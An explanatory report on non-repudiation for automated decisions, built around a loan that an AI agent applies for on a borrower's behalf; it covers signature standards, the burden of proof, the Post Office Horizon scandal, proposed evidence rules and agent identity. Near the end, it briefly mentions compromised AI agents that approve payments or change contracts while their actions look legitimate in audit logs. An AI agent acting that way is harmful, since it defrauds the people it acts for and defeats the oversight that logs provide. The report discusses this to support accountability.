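# Non-repudiation, verification and validation in automated decision systems

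## What does non-repudiation mean in information security?

Non-repudiation is the security requirement that whoever takes an action, such as sending a message or approving a payment, should be unable to deny it credibly later, because there is evidence an outsider can check. Repudiation is the denial itself, whether true or false. The IT Law Wiki's *Repudiation* gives the example of a user who deletes a file and denies it, and whom nobody can contradict because no audit file recorded the deletion. In contract law, repudiation instead means a party's refusal to perform. Engineers developed the requirement for messages between people and firms. It applies equally when one program writes a message and another decides how to act on it, though it is then harder to say whose denial the evidence should refute.

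In this example, an applicant tells an AI assistant to find her a loan of 20,000 euros for a new roof. The assistant is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as sending messages, making payments or changing files. The applicant is its principal, the person on whose behalf it acts, and the company that runs it and keeps its logs is its operator. The assistant fills in a lender's application and sends it. The lender's automated decision system (software whose output decides, or largely decides, a matter affecting someone) approves the application and returns an offer at 6.9 per cent a year. The lender pays out. Four months later, the applicant denies that she ever applied and says that if there is a loan, its rate is 6.9 per cent. The lender denies having offered that rate and has the loan recorded at 8.9 per cent.

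Each side now depends on a record of something the other side did. Someone who depends on a signature or record, and would suffer if it were denied, is usually called the relying party. The lender is the relying party for the application, and the applicant is the relying party for the offer. Either denial could be honest, because a thief may have used the applicant's account or the applicant's copy of the offer may be fabricated. So the evidence has to be good enough to disprove a false denial without discrediting a true one.

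### What the definitions require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a glossary of security terms from government documents, which lists eleven definitions of *non-repudiation*. Some are nearly identical, but the others differ on what the evidence covers and who has to be convinced by it. FIPS 186-5 is NIST's standard for digital signatures, SP 800-53 is its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-57 is its guidance on managing cryptographic keys, and NISTIR 4734 is another NIST report. CNSSI 4009 is the glossary of the US Committee on National Security Systems, which changed its wording in 2015. The main international standard is ISO/IEC 13888-1 (2020).

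| Document | What the service provides | Mentions a third party? | Mentions keys or signatures? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 186-5 | Assurance of the integrity and origin of data, traced to the holder of a private key | Yes | Yes |
| CNSSI 4009, older wording | Proof of delivery for the sender and proof of the sender's identity for the recipient | No | No |
| CNSSI 4009, 2015 | Protection against an individual's false denial of an action, and a way to determine whether the individual took it | No | No |
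| SP 800-53 Rev. 5 | Nearly the same as CNSSI 4009 of 2015 | No | No |
| SP 800-57 Part 1 Rev. 5 | Support for deciding whether a given entity signed a message | Yes | Yes |
| NISTIR 4734 | "Inability to deny responsibility" for a specific act | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 13888-1:2020 | Evidence about a claimed event or action, to resolve disputes over whether it occurred | Yes, an adjudicator | Yes |

These differences start to matter when a person communicates through a machine. Suppose the assistant's operator signed the application with the operator's own key. That signature is enough under FIPS 186-5, because the lender can trace the application to the key's holder. The 2015 wording of CNSSI 4009 concerns whether an individual took the action, and the same signature does little to refute the applicant's denial of that.

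Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (RFC 4949), tells people who write internet standards not to use the older CNSSI wording because it combines two services, proof of origin and proof of receipt, that a system can provide independently. The loan example shows he is right, because a lender could require signed applications and still send unsigned offers.

The definitions differ most sharply in how strong the evidence must be. SP 800-53 turns its definition into a control, AU-10, reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AU-10 Non-repudiation*. The control requires an organisation to provide "irrefutable evidence" that an individual, or a process acting on an individual's behalf, performed certain actions, which the organisation chooses. STIGViewer's *Non-repudiation* shows that NIST assigns the control to the high baseline, so it is required for the systems where a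 failure would do the most damage. Shirey asks for much less. In his account, the service supplies evidence that the parties can store and later show a third party if a dispute arises, but it cannot stop anyone from repudiating a communication.

Shirey's version is the one that a system can meet, because any evidence rests on assumptions, such as that nobody stole the key, and an opponent can always attack those assumptions. AU-10 partly supports this view. Its first enhancement (an optional strengthening of the control) has the organisation bind the identity of whoever produced some information to that information, at a strength the organisation chooses. If the strength can be set low, it is hard to call the result "irrefutable". Another enhancement is more useful for the loan. It has the organisation keep the credentials of whoever reviewed or released information, so if a loan officer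 looked over the offer before it went out, the record would include her credentials.

ISO/IEC (2009), the edition that the 2020 text replaced, made a related distinction between evidence and proof. Evidence helps establish that something happened but need not prove it. Proof is the corroboration that the evidence is valid under the non-repudiation policy in force, which sets the rules for producing evidence, checking it and deciding disputes. By this definition, the same evidence may amount to proof under one policy but not under another.

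Non-repudiation can be defined as the provision of evidence, checkable by a third party, that a given entity took a given action, so that a false denial fails. On identifying the entity, Shirey separates the technical assurance that a particular private key made a signature from the legal question of how well anyone can establish who possessed or controlled that key. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that, for agents, it is possible to prove reliably that a key-holder signed, but proving that a human understood and intended the specific result remains an open problem.

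### Hashes, shared-key codes and signatures

Non-repudiation relies mainly on three cryptographic tools, and only the last gives the lender evidence it can show a judge without outside help.

A hash function turns a string of bits of any length into a short string of fixed length, called the hash. It should be infeasible to find an input that produces a given hash, or a second input with the same hash as a known one. Part 3 of the same standard (ISO/IEC, 2020) also calls for collision resistance when the parties use hashes in evidence, meaning that it is infeasible to find any two inputs with the same hash. In the loan case, a lender that could write two offers with the same hash, one at 6.9 per cent and one at 8.9 per cent, could sign the first and later present the second as the one it signed.

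If someone changes 20,000 to 29,000 in the application, its hash changes too. But computing a hash requires no secret, so whoever alters the application can also compute a new hash to match. Comparing hashes therefore helps only if the original hash is stored where the forger cannot change it.

A message authentication code adds the secret. The two parties share a key *k*. The sender computes a short tag *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) from the key and the message *m*, and sends the message and tag together. The recipient recomputes the tag and compares. Without *k*, nobody can feasibly produce the right tag for a new message, even after seeing the tags of many other messages. The recipient therefore learns that the message is intact and came from someone who holds the key. The trouble begins when the recipient has to persuade somebody else:

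1. The assistant's operator sends the application *m* with the tag *t*. The lender computes MAC(*k*, *m*) and gets *t*.
2. Two parties hold *k*, the operator and the lender. The lender knows that it did not make the tag. It concludes that the operator did, and it is right to act on that.
3. The applicant denies having applied. The lender gives a judge *m*, *t* and also *k*, because the judge cannot test the tag without the key.
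4. The judge computes MAC(*k*, *m*), gets *t*, and concludes that someone who held *k* made the tag.
5. To get from there to the operator, the judge needs the lender's own premise, "we did not make it ourselves". That premise is exactly what an opponent will dispute. If the lender had invented the application, it could have computed the same tag, and the judge would be looking at the same papers.

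The tag is certain to match whether the operator sent the application or the lender forged it. The likelihood ratio between the two explanations is therefore 1, so the tag gives the judge no reason to favour either. The applicant has the same problem when she produces an offer at 6.9 per cent with a shared-key tag, because her assistant's operator could have made that tag.

A digital signature removes the symmetry by using two keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing uses the private key and the message (in practice usually its hash) to produce a signature. Anyone can then run the signature check, which uses the message, the signature and the public key to accept or reject the signature. The lender and the judge can both run it without gaining the ability to sign. If ε is the lender's chance of forging an acceptable signature without the private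 key, the likelihood ratio becomes 1/ε. For a sound scheme, ε is negligible and the ratio is enormous, as long as only the signer has the private key. ISO/IEC's 2009 definition of a digital signature requires protection against forgery, "e.g. by the recipient".

Designers of agent systems still choose shared keys for speed. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway that authorises the actions of AI agents from outside the machine they run on. Each message carries an HMAC, a common message authentication code built from a hash function, and the gateway can reach its decision in microseconds. According to the paper, because the gateway also holds the key, its audit record proves authenticity to the operator but not to an outside adjudicator who doesn't trust the operator. The system's QR-code receipts have the same weakness. The proposed remedy is a private key for each user, which requires more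 key management and slows messages. A shared key may well be enough for a company policing its own agents. It would be a poor choice for the loan, where the two parties sharing the key are the ones likely to end up in dispute.

Shared keys can provide non-repudiation if neither party to the dispute holds one. In ISO/IEC's "secure envelope", the key is known only to a trusted third party, who makes the tag and later checks it. The lender then cannot forge the application, but the judge has to trust the third party instead. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, includes this arrangement among the six mechanisms in its non-repudiation framework. The others are digital signatures, tamper-resistant modules, time-stamping, notaries and third parties that the messages pass through.

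In discussing logs that several organisations share, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a participant's signature on a record of its agents' actions shows that the participant committed itself to the record's accuracy, but does not prove that the actions happened. Better cryptography would not remove this limit. If the lender signs an entry that reads "offer sent, 6.9 per cent", it has committed itself to that statement, but showing that the offer was sent requires other evidence.

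### Integrity, authentication and accountability

Non-repudiation overlaps with three older properties, and people often mistake one of them for it. ISO/IEC's 2009 text defines all three. Data integrity means that nobody has altered or destroyed data without authority. Data origin authentication is corroboration that the source of data is as claimed. Accountability ensures that an entity's actions can be traced uniquely to that entity.

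An application that still reads 20,000 euros has integrity, even if the lender wrote it. A shared-key tag gives the lender origin authentication, which is all it needs to decide whether to process the application. Shirey describes non-repudiation with proof of origin as a strong version of origin authentication, in which the recipient can also prove the source's identity to a third party.

They also differ in timing. When the assistant logs in to the lender's website, the lender confirms who is at the other end. Shirey calls this peer entity authentication and notes that the confirmation holds only at the moment the service provides it. Four months later, all that remains is the lender's own record that the login took place.

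Accountability is the concept most closely related to non-repudiation. According to ISO/IEC (2020), non-repudiation services establish evidence, and evidence establishes accountability. However, a system can provide accountability without non-repudiation. The lender's access log may trace every action to a user account well enough for the lender's own managers, but the applicant has no reason to accept a log that her opponent wrote and stored.

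### From the request to the dispute

ISO/IEC divides the handling of evidence into three phases: generation; transfer, storage and retrieval; and checking. Shirey reproduces a finer scheme of Ford's, from the 1990s, which begins earlier and ends later. For the loan its six phases look like this:

1. **Request.** Before the assistant applies, the lender's interface makes clear that it accepts only signed applications, and the assistant's side asks for a signed offer in return.
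2. **Generation.** The assistant's side signs the application as it goes out, and the lender signs the offer. The party who might later deny the action takes part in this step, so it cannot wait until the two have fallen out.
3. **Transfer.** Each signature goes to the party that may need it, or to a third party for storage.
4. **Checking.** The lender runs the signature check before it pays out, while it can still refuse. The applicant's side does the same with the offer.
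5. **Retention.** Both sides keep the evidence for as long as a dispute is possible.
6. **Dispute.** Someone retrieves the evidence, presents it and checks it again in front of whoever decides.

To rely on a public key, a judge also needs a certificate, which is a certification authority's signed statement that the key belongs to a named party. Retaining usable evidence is difficult because a certificate can expire, or the authority can revoke it, while the evidence is still needed. A roof loan, for example, may run for ten years. Part 3 of the ISO/IEC standard therefore requires that people can still check a signature after the certificate's validity has ended. To make this possible, one side has to use a time-stamping or time-marking service, which supplies evidence that the signature, or its hash, existed before a certain time.

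The ISO/IEC standard excludes the sixth phase, the arbitration of disputes. That limit is sensible for a text about cryptographic mechanisms, but a lender can follow the standard fully and still not know how a court or an ombudsman will judge the result. The security policy therefore has to cover disputes. ISO/IEC holds that non-repudiation is possible only within a clearly defined security policy for a particular application and its legal environment. Part 3 adds that whoever generates the evidence must know beforehand which policy, which kind of evidence and which mechanisms the checker will accept. An assistant dealing with a lender it has just found would need some way to settle all this before it applies.

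### Four services, two messages

The evidence also depends on what someone might deny. ISO/IEC specifies four non-repudiation services in detail, two of which involve a delivery authority, a third party that both sides trust to carry messages. The loan has two messages, the application and the offer, and each needs its own evidence.

| Service | Who produces the evidence | For the application | For the offer |
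|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The sender | The assistant's side cannot credibly deny having written and sent it | The lender cannot credibly deny having written and sent an offer at 6.9 per cent |
| Submission | The delivery authority | The messaging service accepted it for transmission | The messaging service accepted it for transmission |
| Transport | The delivery authority | The messaging service delivered it to the lender | The messaging service delivered it to the assistant |
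| Delivery | The recipient | The lender cannot credibly deny having received it and recognised its content | The assistant's side cannot credibly deny the same |

Both denials in the case are denials of origin, one by each party. A lender that collects signatures on applications but signs nothing itself protects only itself. The other non-repudiation services apply to other disputes. For example, if the lender claims that an application arrived after a promotional rate had ended, evidence of submission and transport would help, and it would come from someone with no stake in the rate.

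The phrase "recognised its content" in the definition of delivery deserves some suspicion. ISO/IEC also names narrower services, including non-repudiation of receipt (the message arrived) and non-repudiation of knowledge (the recipient took notice of its content). There is little difference between the two when a person signs for a letter, but when the assistant's software acknowledges an offer automatically, the acknowledgement is decent evidence that the software received the offer and very weak evidence that the applicant ever saw the rate.

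### Non-repudiation for agents

All of these services concern single messages, whereas an agent produces long runs of actions, many of which never leave its operator's systems. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (Keita and Homan, 2026) is mainly about researchers who might misreport experiments, but it extends the idea to a definition of *agent nonrepudiation*.

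Keita and Homan's definition starts from a designation *D*, a rule that picks out the actions someone must account for, such as tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. For every action *x* that the agent executes with *D*(*x*) = 1, the record must contain an entry that binds together the agent's identity, the action's content (its inputs and outputs as observed at the time) and its position in the order of the session. After the session, nobody, including the agent and its operator, can deny or alter any of these without a checking procedure rejecting the record and locating the bad entry. Keita and Homan do not specify a mechanism, but a hash chain is one candidate.

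The main addition is each message's position in the sequence. Suppose the lender first offered 8.9 per cent, the assistant applied again with a shorter term, and the lender then offered 6.9 per cent. Both offers are genuine and carry valid signatures. Which offer stood when the assistant accepted depends on the order of the messages, and separate signatures on separate messages may not establish that order.

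Keita and Homan also require completeness, meaning that no designated action may take effect before its entry is in the record. Instructing the agent to log its actions is not enough, because a bug or a compromised operator could let an action happen without an entry. So if *D* covers messages to lenders, the system must commit the entry for the application before releasing the application. If *D* leaves out the assistant's conversations with the applicant, even a flawless record may contain nothing about whether she asked for a loan.

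The definition is useful, but it does not answer the applicant's denial, because it ties an action to an agent and the lender wants to tie the action to her. The promise to hold even against the operator is also ambitious. Keita and Homan, who built a tool called K-Veritas to implement their scheme, acknowledge that software-only recording fails against an adversary who controls the operating system or the hardware. An operator usually controls both on its own machines.

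### Two senses of "verification"

The texts above use "verify" in more than one sense. Shirey's glossary defines *verification* as examining information to establish the truth of a claimed fact and, in computer security, as comparing two levels of a system's specification, such as source code and object code. He also recommends saying that people "verify" a signature and "validate" a certificate, because "verify" applies to single facts and "validate" to structures made of them. Engineers who build and test systems use both words for much larger tasks.

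The rest of this report uses *signature check* for the cryptographic test. *Verification* means establishing that a system meets its specified requirements, and *validation* means establishing that it meets the needs of its intended use in its real setting. The lender's offer at 6.9 per cent can pass a signature check even if the lender's pricing rules set the rate at 8.9 per cent. Verification should catch this kind of fault, while validation should establish whether the pricing rules suit the people who apply for roof loans.

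## Does a valid signature prove that someone acted?

A valid signature is very good evidence that somebody used a particular private key to sign a particular message, but much weaker evidence that the key's owner did so. Suppose the applicant in the loan case has her own signing key, and the application has a matching signature. The lender runs the signature check in front of a judge, and it succeeds. The applicant answers that somebody stole her key, and the check cannot rule that out.

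In Shirey's terms, the lender has technical but not legal non-repudiation, because it has not shown who controlled the key. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Technical Requirements for a non-Repudiation Service* (Gindin, 2001), a draft internet standard that has since expired, describes what a purely technical service needs. Gindin expected those features to be necessary for full non-repudiation but acknowledged that they might not be sufficient.

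### Who has to prove a signature?

McCullagh and Caelli (2000), in *Non-repudiation in the digital environment*, argue that the technical use of "non-repudiation" moves the burden of proof from the party relying on a signature to the alleged signer. In common law countries, a person can always deny a signature, either by calling it a forgery or by admitting that it is hers and saying that it was obtained by fraud, undue influence or unconscionable conduct. If she calls it a forgery, whoever relies on the signature has to prove that it is genuine, on the balance of probabilities in a civil case and beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal one. Mason (2003), in *The evidential issues relating to electronic signatures I*, gives the same general rule for England, under which the lender has to prove that the applicant signed.

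Under the technical definitions, a signature is harder to deny. McCullagh and Caelli quote a 1991 handbook, which Caelli co-wrote, that defines non-repudiation as an authentication that nobody can later refute. Applied literally in law, this definition would either require the key's owner to prove that she did not sign or bar her from denying it at all.

McCullagh and Caelli think a valid signature does not prove that someone acted, because the signature check takes place after the signing and tests only the key. For paper documents, the traditional protection against a false denial is a witness who is present when the person signs. A certification authority cannot replace that witness, because it vouches for whose key it is but is not present when somebody uses it.

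Stealing a key can also be easy. McCullagh and Caelli describe a malicious program, hidden in a word-processor document, that finds the file holding the key, sends it to the attacker and deletes itself. They also cite Shamir and van Someren's "lunchtime attack", which finds keys on a large disk by looking for stretches of unusually random data. Signatures that a thief makes with a stolen key pass the same check as the owner's.

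Neither way of assigning the burden of proof works well. The applicant can't prove that she didn't sign, because the theft may have left no trace, and the lender's only evidence that she did is a signature that a thief could have made. Whichever side has the burden will therefore tend to lose.

McCullagh and Caelli mainly criticize Article 13 of the Model Law on Electronic Commerce, a template that the UN's trade law commission offers to countries. Article 13 lets a recipient treat a message as the sender's if the recipient properly applied a procedure that the sender had already agreed to. They say this leaves the alleged signatory to prove a forgery. Mason agrees that the article reverses the burden of proof, but he points out that, according to the official guide, the article is not meant to assign responsibility. He also notes that the article grew out of rules for international credit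 transfers, where a contract normally sets out the procedures.

An assistant that has just found a lender has probably not agreed on a procedure with it, so the part of Article 13 that relies on an agreed procedure would not help the lender. Another part might, because it covers messages from someone whose relationship with the supposed sender gave them access to her way of identifying herself, such as a relative who borrowed her key. But the lender loses this protection if it would have discovered with reasonable care that the message was not hers.

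Legislators have disagreed about the burden too. Australia rejected Article 13 and binds a person only if she sent the message or authorised it. *The Myth of Non-Repudiation*, a column on the Canadian legal website Slaw, describes a 1995 Utah statute that, by contrast, presumed that the person named in a certificate intended to be bound by a signature from an approved system. Critics imagined a grandmother losing her house because she chose a weak password, and the state later repealed the law.

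### Evidence and mathematical proof

The word "proof" adds to the confusion, because a mathematical proof cannot settle whether somebody agreed to a contract or paid for goods. An adjudicator has only observations and prior beliefs, and some of those beliefs may be wrong. Roe (2010) observes in *Cryptography and evidence*, a dissertation he first submitted in 1997, that the amount of mathematics in papers on non-repudiation tempts readers to think that the service delivers a mathematical proof.

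The amount of evidence required is therefore partly a policy choice. Roe notes that wrongly finding that an event happened may be more or less serious than wrongly finding that it didn't, and that an adjudicator can demand stronger evidence where the first mistake would do great harm. NIST's control AU-10 and an ISO framework both use the word "irrefutable". Roe takes it to describe evidence that stays convincing after close study of both sides' arguments, though the conclusion may still be mistaken.

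Roe takes a narrower view than the ISO definitions, claiming that a signature is evidence only that somebody or something invoked the signing mechanism. Designers try to ensure that this happens only when a more interesting event occurs, such as a customer placing an order. The signature is then a strong indication of the order, but accidents can still trigger the mechanism. In the loan case, the lender can show that the mechanism ran on the application, but can only infer that it ran because the applicant wanted a loan, based on how her assistant is supposed to work.

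Roe also rejects the assumption that one party to a dispute must be lying. The people arguing may not have taken part in the event, as when two employees negotiate a contract, change jobs and leave their successors to dispute its terms. Both sides of the loan dispute could be honest. A thief may have applied in the applicant's name, and a fault in the lender's accounts software may have changed 6.9 to 8.9 per cent before any employee looked at the loan. A judge who asked only which side was lying would get this case wrong. Roe wants the evidence to support a reconstruction of what happened, even if it contradicts both parties.

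Owners can also lie about theft. If someone steals a key, its owner needs a way to report the loss so that the certification authority can revoke the certificate. A dishonest owner who regrets signing a contract can use the same procedure to report a theft that never happened. Roe says that good physical security makes real thefts rarer, but that no physical measure makes a false report harder. He knows of no revocation mechanism that removes every doubtful case.

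He gets around this by asking questions that the evidence can answer. One is whether a party's actions were justified, for example whether the lender made every check that its security policy required before it paid out. Another is who has to put matters right. A policy can decide this in advance for cases where doubt remains, even if the result is sometimes unfair. An insurer could reimburse the lender on this basis, using its own standard of evidence and without the applicant's agreement. These answers may settle who pays, but the applicant may also want a court to rule that she never applied.

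### How often is a denial true?

How far a judge should believe a denial depends on how often thieves use stolen keys and how often owners lie. In an illustrative example, with assumed rather than measured rates, thieves make 1,000 of 1,000,000 valid signatures with stolen keys, and the owners deny all 1,000. The owners make the other 999,000 and falsely deny one in 10,000 of them, or about 100. Of the roughly 1,100 denials, about 91 per cent are true.

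In general, let *s* be the share of valid signatures that thieves make and *f* the share of their own signatures that owners falsely deny. If the owners deny every theft, the proportion of denials that are true is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*f*).

The strength of the cryptography does not appear in this formula, because a signature made with the owner's key passes the check whether the owner or a thief made it. The likelihood ratio between these two explanations is therefore 1, as it was for the shared-key tag.

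The result is very sensitive to the assumed rates:

| Signatures by thieves, per million | Owners' false denials | True denials | False denials | Share of denials that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1,000 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 | about 10,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | about 100 | 9% |

So the example shows that judges can't dismiss a denial just because the signature is valid, but not that they should believe everyone who denies a signature. The rates also depend on the rules for handling denials. If lenders wrote off every loan that a borrower denied, more borrowers would deny their loans and *f* would rise, perhaps by a lot.

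Evidence about the particular case can outweigh these averages. With the rates in the first row, the odds are about 10 to 1 that a denial is true. Suppose the lender paid the 20,000 euros into an account that the applicant has used for years and still controls. If a thief would send the money there only one time in 50, while a genuine borrower nearly always would, the odds that her denial is true fall to about 1 to 5, or 17 per cent. Bank records like these may help the lender more than any improvement to the signature.

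### Hardware, witnesses and qualified signatures

Better signing arrangements can make theft rarer. McCullagh and Caelli recommend that people sign only on a trusted computing system, one whose design and source code independent evaluators have examined. The whole computer doesn't have to meet this standard. Their model is the Australian card-payment terminal, which pairs an ordinary, untrusted cash register with a separate, highly trusted PIN pad. If a device like the PIN pad holds the applicant's key and never releases it, a malicious program on her laptop can't copy the key. A witness to the signing can also help by saying who was holding the device.

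Under the UN's 2001 Model Law on Electronic Signatures, as Slaw describes it, a signature counts as reliable if it meets four conditions. The signing data must be linked only to the signatory, and must have been under her sole control when she signed. Any later change to the signature must be detectable, and so must any change to the text where the law requires a signature to protect the text. Good cryptography makes these changes detectable. The link to the signatory depends on how thoroughly a certification authority checked her identity, and her control of the signing key often depends on a user name and password, which are much easier to attack than the signature.

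The EU's eIDAS regulation gives only *qualified* electronic signatures the same legal effect as handwritten ones, the strongest effect it grants. A qualified signature requires a certified signing device and a certificate from a supervised provider. This helps the lender, but McCullagh and Caelli were referring to handwritten signatures when they said that a signatory can always deny a signature.

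Some denials also have nothing to do with keys. The applicant might say that she was under age, drunk, under duress or mistaken about what she was signing, or that consumer protection law makes the contract invalid. Slaw concludes that non-repudiation is a result that someone can claim only after a court has ruled. That seems right about the legal outcome, but the technical work is still worth doing, because a lender with a hardware-backed signature has a much better case than one with a typed name.

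Roe allows that we can be fairly sure, but not certain, that nobody has tampered with a highly tamper-resistant device. A device that keeps its key secret may still sign whatever a compromised computer sends it. If the assistant can use the device without asking the applicant, the signature is even weaker evidence that the applicant did anything, regardless of whom the law holds responsible for an agent's act.

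Better security can also make it harder for the remaining victims of key theft to be believed. In the last row of the table, it has cut theft a hundredfold, and about ten denials in eleven are now false. A judge who has seen many false denials may come to disbelieve them all, including those of the ten people whose keys were stolen.

### The Post Office Horizon case

English courts have caused serious harm by treating computer records as proof of what a person did. In 1999, the Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Horizon's records appeared to show shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office used them to prosecute the people who ran and staffed the branches for theft and fraud, according to Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal*. Courts sent some to prison, and fined others or confiscated their property. Lee Castleton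 went bankrupt after he tried to challenge the Post Office in a civil case. Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* puts the number of convictions between 2000 and 2015 at over 700.

The records showed that Horizon had calculated a shortfall. To infer theft from this, a court had to assume that the calculation was right and that nobody outside the branch had changed the figures. In December 2019, in the group action *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser concluded that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls. He also found that staff at Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, could change branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. An entry in a branch's accounts therefore did not prove that anyone in the branch had made it. Signing the records would not have fixed this, because a signature protects a balance from later changes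 whether or not the balance is right.

The law made these assumptions hard to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 kept a computer-produced statement out of criminal proceedings unless the party offering it showed that the computer had been operating properly and that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking the statement inaccurate because of improper use of the computer. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, thought the section served "no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette, and recommended repeal in 1997. The Post Office had argued for the change in its response to the Commission's consultation, according to Solicitors Journal.

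After the repeal, courts fell back on a common law presumption. IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) quotes the Commission as saying that courts will presume "mechanical instruments" were in order unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Commission made clear that this included computers.

The presumption is rebuttable, but subpostmasters had to produce evidence that Horizon was faulty, and they were less able to get it than the Post Office was. They could not see the faults from the branch counter, and the Post Office did not disclose the bugs it knew about to the people it was prosecuting. The barrister Paul Marshall argues that the Law Commission wrongly assumed that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them through their own input.

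The presumption's share of the blame is debatable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court. This is partly right, because a prosecutor willing to hide bugs might also have been willing to assure a court that the system worked. But the presumption allowed the Post Office to say nothing about Horizon, while section 69 would have required it to provide some evidence, which the defence could have tested.

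### Reform in the United Kingdom and the United States

An Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in 2024 but left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the UK government opened a 12-week consultation on the presumption, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). In September 2026 the consultation's page still listed it as closed, and the government does not appear to have responded.

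The Ministry says it is worried that having to prove every device worked correctly could delay cases, since a fraud prosecution can involve thousands of digital documents. It therefore suggested that a reform might distinguish text messages and social media posts from evidence that software generates. That distinction would be sensible, since the dispute over Horizon was about figures the software had calculated. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, asked for disclosure and regular review of a system's technical standards and performance. Computer Weekly reported that the Society also wanted the government to consider similar safeguards in civil cases, because the consultation covered only criminal ones.

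The loan dispute would be a civil case, and in an English court the lender could offer its record of 8.9 per cent and rely on the presumption that its computers were working. The applicant's signed offer at 6.9 per cent is evidence to the contrary. Without it, she would have to find a fault in a system that only her opponent can inspect, much as the subpostmasters did. Product liability law has begun to address a similar imbalance through duties of disclosure.

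In the United States, the proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would require a party offering some kinds of machine output to show that the output is reliable. The rule, whose text appears in National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026), would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness and that evidence would have to meet Rule 702, the federal standard for expert testimony, if it came from a human witness. The output would then have to help the court, rest on sufficient facts or data, come from reliable principles and methods, and reflect a reliable application of them to the case. Simple instruments such as thermometers and scales would be exempt.

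The lender's stored interest rate would probably fall outside the rule, because recording a rate takes no expertise. The rule would more plausibly cover a fraud-detection model's estimate of a 97 per cent chance that the applicant herself had applied. Horizon's shortfalls are harder to classify, because they looked like plain bookkeeping but came from complicated software that almost nobody in court understood.

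Much of the opposition concerns this boundary. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) objected that, taken literally, "machine-generated" would include an ordinary computer printout. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a similar complaint from the American Association for Justice that the rule could impose heightened standards on location data and surveillance footage that courts now admit routinely. Other critics expect the cost of technical experts to favour rich litigants. Some find the rule too narrow because it covers only evidence that a party admits a machine produced, so it does not address suspected deepfakes.

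The proposal has stalled. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish it, with the Department of Justice dissenting. The committee's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) for May 2026 records two hearings and more than 70 written comments. At that meeting the committee decided not to advance the rule, and in June the Standing Committee above it sent the proposal back for revision and further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

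The advisory committee discussed the rule again on October 15, 2026, with a panel of experts. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence. For now, a US lender offering its fraud model's output in court without an expert would usually have to show only that the output was relevant and authentic.

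## Whose action is it when an AI agent acts?

Suppose the lender's log records the application in one line, with the applicant's account number, the time and the words "application submitted". The line can be accurate without showing which process sent the application, which model that process used, who authorised it or who is responsible for it. The process might be a broker's agent that the applicant has never heard of, running a language model from a company that neither she nor the lender deals with. She might have authorised the application through her assistant, or a thief might have. Responsibility is a legal question, and it may fall on someone who did not run the process, supply the model or authorise the application.

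The applicant's denial is mainly about authority. She may accept that a broker's agent sent the application but say that it never had her permission.

### Agents that use a person's own login

People most often blur these questions by giving an agent their own password. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post that draws on public comments and talks with the industry, calls this "a common pattern". The lender's log would then show the same entry under the applicant's login whether she filled in the form herself, her assistant did, or a thief did after taking the password from the assistant.

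API keys cause similar trouble. An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to an online service, and anyone who holds it can use it. NIST notes that people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many people also run agents on their own computers under their own accounts, so every command the agent gives counts as theirs. Enterprise Security Tech, reporting on security guidance for AI agents, describes compromised agents that approve payments or change contracts while their actions look legitimate in audit logs.

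The remedy in NIST's post is to give each agent its own identifier and credentials, tied to the identity of the person or system operating it. A company can do this for its employees' agents because it controls the accounts and usually the machines. This is harder for the loan, because the lender does not control the identity of a consumer's assistant and may be unable to tell the assistant from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for logging in, is in the early stages of developing credentials for agents that link to a user's identity.

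### What NIST asked, and what it has answered

In February 2026, NIST published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), a draft concept paper for a possible demonstration project, and asked the public how to ensure non-repudiation for agents' actions and tie those actions back to human authorisation. NIST also asked how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how it might convey the intent behind an action, and how organisations should issue, update and revoke agents' keys.

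NIST's project would begin with agents inside companies. Booth and colleagues left external agents from untrusted sources out of the initial effort, with public-facing and individual agents as candidates for later. The initial effort would therefore not cover an assistant that visits a lender's website on behalf of someone the lender doesn't know. Starting inside companies is reasonable, but it leaves out the disputes in which non-repudiation matters most, those between parties with no common employer to settle them.

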